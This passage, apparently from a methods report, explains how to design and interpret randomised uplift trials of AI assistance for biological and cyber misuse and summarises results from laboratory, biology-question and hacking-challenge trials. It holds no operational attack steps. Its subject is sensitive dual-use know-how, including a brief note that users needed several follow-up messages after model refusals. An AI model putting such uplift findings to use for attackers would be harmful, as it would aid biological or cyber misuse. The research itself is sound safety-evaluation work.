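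Even with a pilot and expert advice, the researchers in the laboratory trial misjudged how hard the tasks would be. Assembling DNA and producing a virus were harder than they expected, while growing cells was easier. They suggest larger pilots, or more time for participants to finish. Researchers can also calculate the sample size needed for several plausible completion rates in the control group, and budget for the largest. If participants join gradually, an independent statistician can check the overall completion rate partway through, without comparing the groups, and recommend recruiting more people if it is low. The laboratory trial couldn't do this because all its participants started together.

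### Description before power

Romero-Severson and colleagues reject much of this approach. They argue that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power or formal hypothesis tests, because participants vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and the outcomes are too hard to measure. In their view, researchers should record in detail what people do, including the number and kinds of mistakes at each stage, and give those observations as much weight as completion rates. They also say regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

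In a pilot study at Los Alamos, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Half of them had ChatGPT o1 as well as the internet.

| Result | Internet only | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

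The most useful findings were about how people used the AI. Participants complained that o1's answers were too detailed and that reading them slowed their work. The confusion over non-existent red buttons in earlier sessions also made the researchers think that one possible safeguard would be for a model to refuse to give specific instructions for operating common biology equipment.

These findings needed only a few people, for the reason Nielsen gave. If a difficulty affects 31% of users, a trial with five people has an 84% chance of revealing it. But we can learn almost nothing about uplift from the completion rates. With five people per group, a difference between the groups would have to be at least four successes to be significant in a one-sided 5% test. The results are consistent with uplift, as Romero-Severson and colleagues say, but also with no uplift or a negative effect. If the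 true completion rates were 60% and 80%, a trial would need about 79 people per group to have 80% power.

Small groups are misleading because people vary, which is a reason to recruit more participants. A detailed description doesn't remove the problem, because an observer who watches five people struggle with the AI's instructions can't tell how many of them would have struggled without it. Some decisions also require a yes or no, such as whether to release a model. A developer that justifies a release by saying that uplift is small needs an upper limit on the uplift.

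Romero-Severson and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the group with AI should have about 1/p people, where p is the chance that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. For a very determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people. They justify this size as a way to detect successes that happen about 1% of the time, but 100 people have only a 63% chance of producing at least one such success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A 95% chance would take 299 people. People who each try once also can't learn from earlier failures, as one attacker who tries 100 times would.

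The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that larger studies are better, other things being equal. They propose large trials, perhaps run by a consortium, to find the exact points where uplift happens, which researchers would then turn into benchmarks to run on every new model. To decide which points matter, they would need enough participants to distinguish a real effect from chance.

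## Running a trial that another team could repeat

Even a trial with enough participants can give a result that another team would not get. For example, the researchers may change the definition of success after seeing the data, or people in the control group may use AI on their own phones. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes in unusual detail how researchers tried to prevent such problems in the 2025 laboratory trial.

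### Registering the plan and collecting forecasts

Researchers register a trial by filing a dated plan with an independent website before they start. The plan states the main measure, what counts as success, how many people will take part and how the researchers will analyse the results. Without a registered plan, a team that measured 20 things could report only the one that came out well. If the AI had no effect and each of 20 unrelated measures had a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

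The laboratory trial's researchers registered their main plan before participants began. They registered a fuller statistical plan after the trial had started, but before the people analysing the data knew who had used AI. Registering it earlier would have been better, but the delay matters little if the analysts didn't know, because they couldn't have chosen a method that favoured one group.

The researchers also changed some of the standards for success. On the second day, they added an easier standard for the first exercise, which tested how accurately people measured liquids, because few were passing and nobody could move on without passing. After the trial ended, but before the analysts knew which group each participant was in, they cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original because they had given participants too little material to reach the first target reliably.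 These reasons are reasonable, and readers can judge them because the paper explains and dates each change. When a standard changes, it is safest to report results under both the old one and the new one.

Researchers should also ask people to predict the results, because almost any finding can seem obvious afterwards. The experts and skilled forecasters surveyed for the laboratory trial expected AI to more than double the completion rate, but it did not. Without those forecasts, a reader could have said that everyone knew AI wouldn't help novices in a laboratory. According to the paper, forecasters overestimate effects in social science too.

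People can forecast a trial's results and still disagree about what they would mean. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested asking decision-makers before a trial how well its tasks represent the real danger. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which results would change their conclusion about a model's risk, and whether they registered those results beforehand. In their hypothetical example, a developer tells two government institutes before testing which results would count towards a higher risk level, including an uplift of at least 30 percentage points among novices.

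### Assigning people at random

In the laboratory trial, an independent statistician used a program to assign all 153 people to the two groups at once, after the training, so anyone who dropped out during training was never in either group. The program used public random numbers from NIST. The researchers had registered in advance which numbers they would use, so nobody could repeat the draw until they liked the groups. The statistician put the list straight into a database that hid it from the staff.

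The program assigned people separately within the morning and afternoon sessions to make sure there was enough bench space, and the groups came out at 76 and 77. If researchers instead tossed a coin for each of the 153 people, the split would be 70 to 83 or more uneven about a third of the time. To avoid this, they can randomise people in blocks of four, with two from each block going to each group. The 2026 guidelines for randomised trials of AI recommend using blocks in trials with fewer than 500 people, within sets of participants who have similar skill in the subject and with AI.

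Researchers should measure those skills before they assign participants to groups. The laboratory trial ran its baseline surveys at the fifth session, after the AI group had been using the models for several days. By then, participants' answers about their confidence with AI, for instance, might partly reflect their experience in the trial.

### Blinding the assessors

Participants know whether they have a chatbot, so researchers can't hide this from them the way a drug trial hides who gets the placebo. People who expect AI to help may try harder. But researchers can blind whoever judges the results by not telling them which group each participant was in.

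The laboratory trial gave each participant a nickname, such as "Wise Wolf", for everyday use and a secret code, such as WZQZ, that went only on samples. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before passing them on. The coordinators knew who was in which group, but they had no part in judging samples or analysing data. Laboratory instruments made most of the measurements, so an assessor's hopes could have little effect on them.

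Blinding is harder when people judge written work, because assessors may recognize answers copied from a chatbot. Researchers can remove the formatting, shuffle the answers and ask assessors to guess which group each one came from. If the guesses are much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

Two people should grade at least some of the answers independently. Suppose two nurses grade 100 written care plans. Each passes 80, and they agree on 86. That sounds good, but nurses who passed 80% of the plans at random would agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa measures how much better they did than that:

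κ = (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The 2026 guidelines recommend setting a minimum in advance and give 0.70 as an example for a similar statistic. These nurses would need clearer grading rules and more practice.

### Keeping AI from the control group

Paskov and colleagues distinguish contamination, in which people in the control group use AI themselves, from spillover, in which AI's advice reaches them through other people. A control participant who overhears an AI's tip at lunch has broken no rule, but the tip can still make the groups more alike.

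In the laboratory trial, participants worked on laptops and phones that the researchers supplied. The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post questions. The two groups worked in separate rooms. Participants were not supposed to study the tasks at home, but the researchers couldn't prevent it.

In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Others may have used AI without admitting it, so several of the practitioners recommend an amnesty after the trial, in which participants can admit to cheating without losing their pay. Researchers can also monitor devices and schedule the groups at different times.

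A little contamination reduces the measured effect only slightly. In the invented dosing trial, if a tenth of the control group had secretly used the chatbot and done as well as the chatbot group, the control rate would have risen from 50% to 53% (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 80), and the risk ratio would have fallen from 1.6 to 1.51. If half the control group had used it, the ratio would have fallen to 1.23.

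McCaslin and colleagues also warn about physical contamination. If one participant spills something in a shared laboratory cabinet, the next person's cells may die. The two results are then linked, so the trial provides less evidence than it would if every participant's result were independent.

### Dropouts and people who ignore the AI

Researchers should analyze all participants in their assigned groups, including those who left the trial or never opened the chatbot. This intention-to-treat analysis preserves the balance that random assignment created, which is lost when researchers remove people because of what they did later.

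The choice of which participants to include in the analysis can affect whether a result looks significant. In the laboratory trial, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions, 13 from the AI group and 12 from the control group. With everyone included, the AI group's lead in growing cells fell just short of significance (P = 0.059). Among only the 128 people with good attendance, it was significant (P = 0.025). The researchers had made the analysis of all 153 people their main one, so they couldn't switch to the more striking result. A committee that didn't know which group each person was in decided who had attended enough.

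When people drop out before their results are measured, researchers can test how much the missing results could change the finding. Suppose ten parents leave each group of 100 in the dosing trial, and of those who remain, 72 in the chatbot group and 45 in the control group find the right dose. Counting everyone who left as a failure gives a ratio of 72 to 45, or 1.6. In the worst case for the chatbot, all ten who left the control group would have succeeded and all ten who left the chatbot group would have failed, but the chatbot group would still do better, by 72 to 55, or a ratio of 1.31.

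People offered an AI may not use it, so the effect of offering it can differ from the effect of using it. In the laboratory trial, use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the pieces of words that models process. Suppose a chatbot group does 30 percentage points better than the control group, but only three-quarters of the chatbot group opened the chatbot and nobody in the control group did. The effect on those who used it is then about 30 / 0.75 = 40 points, assuming that the offer did nothing for people who never opened it. A company deciding whether to offer the chatbot to the public needs the 30-point figure, because some of the public will ignore it too. In a misuse trial, the 40-point figure may be more relevant, since a determined attacker would probably use the AI.

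### Nine problems that practitioners describe

Paskov and colleagues interviewed the 16 practitioners in July and August 2025. Ten had worked on only one uplift study. Of the 16 studies the practitioners discussed, six were about biology and seven examined misuse. Three of the studies will probably never be published, for security or commercial reasons. The researchers invited 53 people, and only one person from an AI company agreed to talk, so the interviews provide little evidence about how companies run their own trials.

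The researchers sorted the problems into nine types and judged how far each was peculiar to language models.

| Problem | Peculiar to language models? | Main remedies proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks cover only some routes to a goal | No | Shared libraries of tasks |
| No obvious control group | Partly | Agreed conventions for comparisons |
| The right people are hard to recruit | No | Studying releases that reach users in stages |
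| Skill with AI varies and changes | Partly | Measuring skill, training people, grouping by skill |
| The model changes during the study | Yes | Fixed versions |
| AI or its advice reaches the control group | Partly | Blocking, monitoring, separation, amnesties |
| Participants' expectations affect results | Partly | Blinding assessors, further analysis afterwards |
| Secrecy limits what researchers can report | No | Expert advisory boards, fuller reports for approved readers |
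| Results go out of date | No | Shared tasks and comparisons, clear statements of scope |

The practitioners also suggested using AI agents as stand-in participants in a pilot. An agent might find a loophole in a task before the researchers pay 100 people to do it, though it can't show how a tired beginner would behave.

Most of these problems also arise in medical trials, but a drug company knows that its pills stay the same throughout a trial. Researchers who test a chatbot through its ordinary website may not know whether it has changed from one week to the next.

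### Models that change during a trial

One practitioner planning a cybersecurity study noticed that the public models could run code and install programming tools. Later, what was supposedly the same model began refusing more requests. The provider had updated it, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version. The practitioner said that if researchers miss such a change during a three-month study, "you're comparing apples and oranges".

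If a model update during the trial reaches the whole AI group at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result is an average across versions. Suppose the uplift is 10 percentage points with the old version and 30 with the new one, and 60% of participants finish before the update. The measured uplift will be about 18 points (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30), which is wrong for both versions. If the update reaches only some participants, or only one of two models being compared, the comparison may be unfair.

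Researchers who enrol people gradually should run the control group and the AI group side by side throughout the trial. If they tested the control group in March and the AI group in April, they couldn't separate the effect of the AI from anything else that changed in between.

The models used in the laboratory trial changed by design. Participants in the AI group started on 26 June 2025 with the models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended, so people who did a task in August may have had better help than those who did it in July. A team repeating the trial would have to choose between copying that schedule and using one set of models throughout.

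A trial meant to inform the release of a particular model needs a fixed version of it, sometimes called a snapshot. Developers often give programmers access to dated versions, while the model name in a public app may refer to whichever version is newest. The researchers should get the provider to promise in writing that the version will stay available and unchanged until the trial ends. They can be more certain of this if they run the model on their own computers, but many developers don't allow it.

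Even a fixed version can behave differently if the provider changes something around it, such as a safety filter. The researchers should therefore save:

- the exact model version and the time of every reply
- the hidden instructions given to the model, and settings such as how much randomness it uses
- the tools it could use, such as web search or running code
- the safeguards that were on, and every refusal
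- the whole conversation, including images and files
- any outages or long delays

Participants have to agree to have their conversations recorded, since people tell chatbots private things. To detect changes during the trial, the researchers can send the model the same 200 test questions every morning. If it normally refuses about four of them and one day refuses 16, something has probably changed, even if the provider has announced nothing. The researchers can record the date and compare the trial's results from before and after it.

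### Whether different teams find the same problems

Two teams may reach different conclusions about the same product, even if both use careful methods. Usability researchers have tested this in the Comparative Usability Evaluation (CUE) studies, which the Danish specialist Rolf Molich organised. Several professional teams evaluated the same product without seeing each other's work.

In one early study, nine teams tested the email service Hotmail. Center Centre's *Learning from the Work of Others* reports that the teams wrote 51 different tasks for participants, with almost no overlap. Molich thought each task was well designed, so the differences came from what each team thought was worth testing.

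In the fourth study, 17 teams evaluated the website of the Hotel Pennsylvania in New York, nine by testing it with users and eight by expert review. They reported 340 different problems. Only nine of these appeared in more than half of the teams' reports, while 205 (60%) appeared in just one. The study classed 61 of those 205 as serious or critical. A hotel that hired one team would have received a long list of plausible problems but missed most of what the others found.

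Different tasks and participants explain some of this, but not all. In the ninth study, Molich gave 35 professionals the same five videos of people using a car rental website. The professionals reported more than 200 problems between them, but their lists still mostly differed, and few problems appeared on more than half of them. They also often disagreed about how severe a problem was. Usability researchers call this the evaluator effect.

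A shared method of analysis may not resolve disagreements between teams. When several laboratories reanalysed their own findings with the same structured method, they agreed with each other no more than before. The method did make individual analysts more consistent and their reasoning easier for others to check.

### Why measurements agree better

*Rent a Car in Just 0, 60, 240 or 1,217 Seconds?* (Molich and Chattratichart, 2010) describes the eighth study, in which 15 teams measured the usability of the rental website Budget.com. The teams chose very different approaches, but those with similar approaches often got similar results. Six teams used unmoderated tests, in which participants work alone online, and the paper describes fundamental problems with these tests.

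Stage (2009) reports one team's measurements of how long people took to reserve a car on a website that said it could be done in 60 seconds. The ten participants took about 7.5 minutes on average, and their times ranged from just over four minutes to just under 17. Because the times varied so much, the average is uncertain by roughly three minutes either way. Another team could easily have measured an average of six or nine minutes, but it would still have concluded that the 60-second claim was wrong.

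We can reasonably expect more agreement on a measurement than on a list of problems. Before the test, a team can define how to measure the time taken to make a reservation, and every participant then contributes to the average. A list of problems has no such definition, so each evaluator decides whether a pause is a problem, whether two similar pauses are the same problem, and whether the problem is worth reporting.

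Chance also affects lists of problems more. Suppose a product has many problems that each affect 10% of users, and two teams with perfect judgement each test it with five people. Each team will find about 41% of the problems. Their lists will share about 17% of the problems (0.41 × 0.41) and together cover about 65%, so only about a quarter of the problems found will be on both lists.

Measurements are hard to compare if teams define them differently. One team may start the clock when the page loads and another when the participant has finished reading the instructions. Teams may also differ on how to treat people who gave up, either leaving them out or counting the full time limit for them. A second team therefore needs the exact rule for each measure, including what happens when a participant asks for help.

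An uplift trial measures the completion rate, but the explanation for that rate is usually a list of problems that a researcher identified by reading the saved conversations. One researcher might conclude that people failed because they asked vague questions, while another might blame the model's long replies. At least two people should therefore classify the conversations separately before they compare notes.

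### Repeating an uplift trial

Other researchers can check a trial by running the same analysis on the same data, which catches mistakes in the code, or by trying other reasonable analyses of the data. They can also run the trial again with new people, which is the only one of these checks that tests whether the original participants were unusual.

A result that passes one check can fail another. The 2026 guidelines cite a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely matched its estimate. Repeats with new participants typically found effects less than half as large as the originals. AI trials may not follow the same pattern, but a large uplift in a single trial deserves some caution.

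Repeating an uplift trial is much harder than rerunning a benchmark. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that when reviewers ask about another model, researchers have to recruit new participants, which may not be realistic. Another pointed out that even the same people would perform differently six months later, because they would be more used to AI. The laboratory trial and the Los Alamos pilot both put novices in a laboratory, but they used different tasks, models and amounts of time, so neither repeats the other.

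The laboratory trial's researchers published their registration, analysis plan and code, which would help another team repeat it. To test a newer model, that team could use three groups: one with no AI, one with a model from the original trial (provided someone has kept it) and one with the new model. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the old result still held, and the third would show what the new model added.

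People also need a sensible way to decide whether two trials agree. Suppose the dosing trial found a risk ratio of 1.6, with a 95% interval from 1.29 to 1.99, and a repeat found 1.2, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.49. The first result is significant and the second isn't, so it is tempting to call the repeat a failure. But the trials should be compared with each other:

(ln 1.6 − ln 1.2) / √(0.112² + 0.112²) = 0.288 / 0.158 = 1.8

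Here 0.112 is the standard error of each logarithm. The result is below 1.96, so chance could explain the difference. Averaging the two logarithms gives a combined ratio of about 1.39, with an interval from 1.19 to 1.62. The chatbot probably helps, but by less than the first trial's estimate.

### What the reporting standards ask for

STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Among other things, a report should describe the danger each test is relevant to, how the developer got the best performance from the model, and how human experts compare. It should also state how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone important disagreed. Each criterion scores one point, half a point or nothing. The score measures how well the developer described a test, so a bad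 test can score highly.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate the standard. For 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one report met the criterion in full or in part. No report met the other seven. No report included a sample question, full details of how the developer elicited the model's performance, or a description of the results that would have proved its conclusion wrong. Developers may have improved their reporting since then.

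Details such as the version of a test can change how two models compare. OpenAI tested o3 on a version of a virology benchmark with one right answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. On the harder version that the benchmark's makers recommend, in which a model has to find every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the first comparison could have concluded that the new model was no better at virology.

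STREAM's criteria don't cover uplift trials, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on them. Researchers should report how they chose the task, recruited people, defined "novice" and dealt with cheating, as well as what training participants had and which models they used. They should also state what the trial was too small to show. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that developers' reports often don't state whether people had a day or a week for a task, or even whether the task was a multiple-choice exam.

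McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer withhold from publication any details that could help an attacker, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. This is better than asking readers to trust the developer, though its value depends on how independent the body is and how much it saw.

The 2026 guidelines were written for randomised trials and have 33 items. They distinguish between researchers who only describe what they did, those who share their data and code, and those who let an outsider confirm that the shared material is complete and works. The strongest evidence comes when others have also repeated the analysis or the trial. The guidelines are new, and nobody has shown that following them produces better trials. A small team may struggle to meet all 33 items.

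They also ask researchers to disclose who paid for the trial and who made decisions about it. The laboratory trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, and staff from several AI companies helped with its design and operations. The paper says funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. The industry's involvement doesn't make the result wrong, but readers should know about it when a trial finds little uplift from the companies' models.

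### A checklist for reading a published trial

- **Plan:** Did the researchers register the main measure and analysis before they could see the results? Do they explain every change?
- **Prediction:** Did anyone state beforehand what result would count as dangerous, or as good enough?
- **Assignment:** Who assigned people to groups, and could that person have influenced who went where?
- **Control group:** What could these people use, and how do the researchers know that they didn't use AI?
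- **Use:** How many people in the AI group barely used it?
- **Dropouts:** Does the main analysis include everyone assigned? Did more people leave one group than the other?
- **Model:** Is there an exact version, and would the researchers have noticed if it had changed?
- **Assessors:** Did they know the groups? If they used judgement, how often did they agree?
- **Measures:** Are the rules exact enough for a stranger to score the same session and get the same answer?
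- **Size:** What is the largest uplift, and the largest harm, that the confidence interval allows?
- **Independence:** Who paid, who could delay or stop publication, and has an outsider checked the data?
- **Repetition:** Has another team run it with new participants? If not, could it do so from what the researchers published?

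## What trials of biological and cyber misuse have found

In 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a trial in which people worked through parts of a biological attack on paper, some of them using a language model. Neither trial found a statistically significant benefit from the model. Researchers have since tested people on laboratory work, difficult biology questions and hacking challenges.

### The laboratory trial, task by task

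By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could outperform 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the 2025 laboratory trial to find out whether models like this would help novices do the physical work. The 153 participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The main measure was whether they completed the three core ones: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. (The virus was a harmless type that can't reproduce by itself and is easier to make than influenza.)

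| Task | With AI (77 people) | Without AI (76 people) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
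| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these results on its own shows that AI helped or hurt. The result in the bottom row is especially fragile, because one more success in the AI group would have given both groups five successes.

The best evidence of uplift comes from the task of growing cells. Half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31, compared with day 45 for the control group. The restricted mean time to success, which also accounts for people who never succeeded, was six days shorter with AI (95% interval 1 to 11 days). People with AI also needed fewer attempts, typically three instead of four. However, the researchers compared the groups on several tasks and in several ways without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so this result could still be due to chance.

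The AI group led on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, all except the last step of assembling DNA. In a statistical model, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96% for each task after the first. Results on the milestones, a simpler measure of partial progress, were less consistent. Ten people in each group reached the milestone for producing a virus, but 14 people in the AI group passed the whole task. The milestone measured a different property of the sample, and the researchers had lowered the standard for passing, so the milestone wasn't really a halfway point.

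The pooled risk ratio for a typical task was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). If 20% of novices could do such a task without AI, about 28% could do it with AI, though the true figure might be anywhere from 15% to 52%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* calls the benefit modest. That fits the central estimate, but the interval also includes a much larger rise, from 20% to 50%.

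The forecasts for the core tasks, 12% without AI and 27% with it, were both too high, so the forecasters had underestimated the difficulty of the laboratory work and probably overestimated the AI as well. One of the trial's researchers wrote in a METR post that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result. The trial is evidence against an uplift of 15 percentage points under these conditions, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points. But the forecasts also implied a ratio of 2.25 (27 / 12), which the trial does not rule out, because the interval for the risk ratio extends to 2.62. A ratio like that would mean many more successes among people with a higher starting rate.

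Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. The 127 who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, a score that only about one person in six exceeds. People with higher scores did better at growing cells, whereas heavier use of AI did not clearly predict success. The trial therefore tested fairly capable people who lacked laboratory practice, rather than typical members of the public. It directly covers only one danger, a novice doing the physical work. METR expects trials of AI-assisted teams of experts to be substantially harder to run, partly because success is harder to define in novel research than in an established procedure.

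### Wrong advice in the DNA task

Some people thought the result confirmed that the need for tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from hands-on experience, protects against misuse. Others thought the mid-2025 models simply weren't good enough. The DNA task seemed to support the first view. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 finished, so the other 44 appeared to have failed in the laboratory.

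In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published a reanalysis of the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and decide how to join them. This part needs only a computer, so AI should have been particularly useful. Many people who requested the right pieces also requested wrong ones, and some then used the wrong ones, so Rodriguez and colleagues reclassified everyone by what they used in their last attempt.

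| AI group | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces of DNA | 56 | 33 |
| Could have succeeded at the hands-on stage | 56 | 29 |
| Finished the task | 12 | 12 |

Four of the 33 people with the right pieces used the wrong method to join them, which leaves 29. Counting only those 29 people raises the success rate at the hands-on stage from 21% (12 / 56) to 41% (12 / 29). Of the 48 people who requested materials but didn't finish, 31 ended with an approach that could not have worked, whatever their hands-on skill.

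The original researchers had already noticed that the models often recommended wrong materials. They found that people with AI made their first request sooner than the control group but got the right materials at about the same rate. The reanalysis shows how many people's attempts such mistakes may have spoiled. It also makes one of the 22 steps, requesting the right materials, less meaningful. The AI group's lead on that step is weak evidence of progress if people could get credit for a request that included wrong materials too.

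This changes the explanation of the trial's result, though the AI group still had 12 successes in the DNA task against the control group's 14. It is no longer reasonable to treat all the failures as proof that novices need years of practice at the bench, because better advice might have been enough to get many of the novices to the hands-on stage with a workable plan.

Nobody can know how many of those people would then have succeeded. If all 60 who requested materials had done as well as the 29 with a workable plan, the number of successes would have been:

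60 × (12 / 29) ≈ 25

That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the control group. The estimate is probably too high, because people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful at the bench. Classifying people by their last attempt could also exaggerate the effect of bad advice, since someone might have started with the right pieces, failed through clumsiness, and then switched to the wrong ones. The recoded numbers describe the AI group, so they don't show whether people choosing without AI made more or fewer of these mistakes.

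Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the errors and answer badly written questions much better. Both improvements matter for novices, who may not know which details to include. The researchers therefore suggest that future trials could find greater uplift. This is plausible, but it is based on tests of the models' answers, and people in a new trial might still misunderstand good advice or fail at the lab work.

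SecureBio had taken a public position on tacit knowledge nine days before the reanalysis appeared. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Mak also worked on the reanalysis. The recoding would be more convincing if a team with no stake in the argument classified the same notebooks and got similar numbers, though this overlap is no reason to reject it.

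### Biology questions on a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks and found a much larger effect. People with AI did better than people with the internet alone on seven of the eight. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI, or roughly 3.4 times as high. The paper's headline figure, that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio.

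The size of the gain varied. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without it, while experts without AI scored 31.0%. On one programming task, the scores were 77.8% with AI and 16.7% without it. People with AI did slightly worse on only one task, the virology task for which everyone received the key scientific paper (53.4% against 58.2%). This result is hard to interpret because the models had not received the paper and the researchers had accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions.

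On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the best model alone again beat novices using AI, by 60.5% to 42.2%. One reason may be that the novices trusted the models too little. Most participants with AI (83.1%) tried to check its answers, and those who deferred to it more tended to do better. A beginner who overrules a more accurate model will often replace a right answer with a wrong one. Deference and better scores may also be linked because people deferred more when the model's answer was clearly good.

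Participants' views of what helped them were probably unreliable. Explanations of concepts were the most common choice for the most useful kind of help (35%), and only 12% chose finding errors. But when the researchers used a language model to analyse the written responses, they found that AI greatly increased how often people corrected major errors and had no significant effect on how often they gave independent explanations.

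The researchers randomly assigned the 47 participants with technical backgrounds to a condition. The ten without a scientific background instead alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, so what they learned from the AI may have carried over to the next task. A few participants also found some of the test questions online.

### Why the two biology studies differ

The laboratory participants and the people answering questions used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain much of the difference. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a comparison of the two studies, concludes that AI is lowering the mental barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. A novice answering a question only has to recognise the answer when a model supplies it and write it down, while a novice in a laboratory also has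 to keep cells alive.

That explanation is sensible but too simple, given the later reanalysis. Choosing pieces of DNA was a mental task, and many people in the AI group got it wrong. As in the ChatBench conversations, beginners may have left out facts that the models needed.

The outcomes were also different. Zhang and colleagues counted each answer separately, while the laboratory trial's main measure required success at three difficult tasks. A fairer comparison uses a single laboratory task and the same scale. For growing cells, the odds ratio is:

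(53 / 24) / (42 / 34) = 1.79

This ratio is still well below 4.16, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.92 to 3.46, and the interval for the questions from 2.63 to 6.87. The difference between the two ratios is close to the limit of what chance could produce. So the studies disagree less than "four times more accurate" and "no significant difference" suggest.

The control group in the laboratory trial also had more opportunity to catch up. For eight weeks, they could watch demonstrations on YouTube, learn from their failures and try again as often as they liked. People answering biology questions had only hours, and videos of laboratory technique would have helped them little.

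The participants' backgrounds may have mattered too. Half of the laboratory participants came from the biological sciences, whereas the ten people who answered most of the written questions had no scientific background, and people who know less about a subject may have more to gain from AI. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants were also practised at testing language models, which probably helped them. Because the studies differed in all these ways at once, it isn't possible to tell how much each difference contributed.

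Neither study tested a case in which the novice does only the mental work. *From Protocol to Pipette* describes a person who uses AI to design an experiment and then has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The results on computer-based questions would be more relevant to that case than the failures in the laboratory, although a commercial laboratory might notice and refuse a suspicious order.

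### Hacking challenges

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All participants attempted cybersecurity challenges, including three attack chains. Each chain was a series of linked challenges that made up a complete attack on a practice system.

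AI made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates for whole attack chains. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, so those chains could show very little about uplift. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues see this as limited evidence that AI narrows the gap between unskilled and skilled people, as other studies have found.

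The evidence is limited. If half of the participants were novices, with about 39 in each group, and completion rates were near 50%, the 95% interval for the novices' 18-point gain would extend about 22 points either side. The interval for the 13-point difference between the gains of novices and technical participants would be wider, at about 31 points either side. The true gain for technical participants could easily have been as large as the gain for novices.

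Novices benefited most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", because AI seemed to give people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. This could matter even if few of them finish, because more people may keep trying to hack if AI makes the start less discouraging, and some of them may acquire the skills they lack. The researchers therefore advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers as well as to fix known weaknesses.

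Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both comparisons also exclude people who did not finish, and AI may have affected who finished.

### Refusals and bad advice

In the cyber trial, half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request. Of those, 40% (about a fifth of everyone with AI) needed at least three follow-up messages. The refusals slowed people down, but the summary figures don't show how many gave up because of them.

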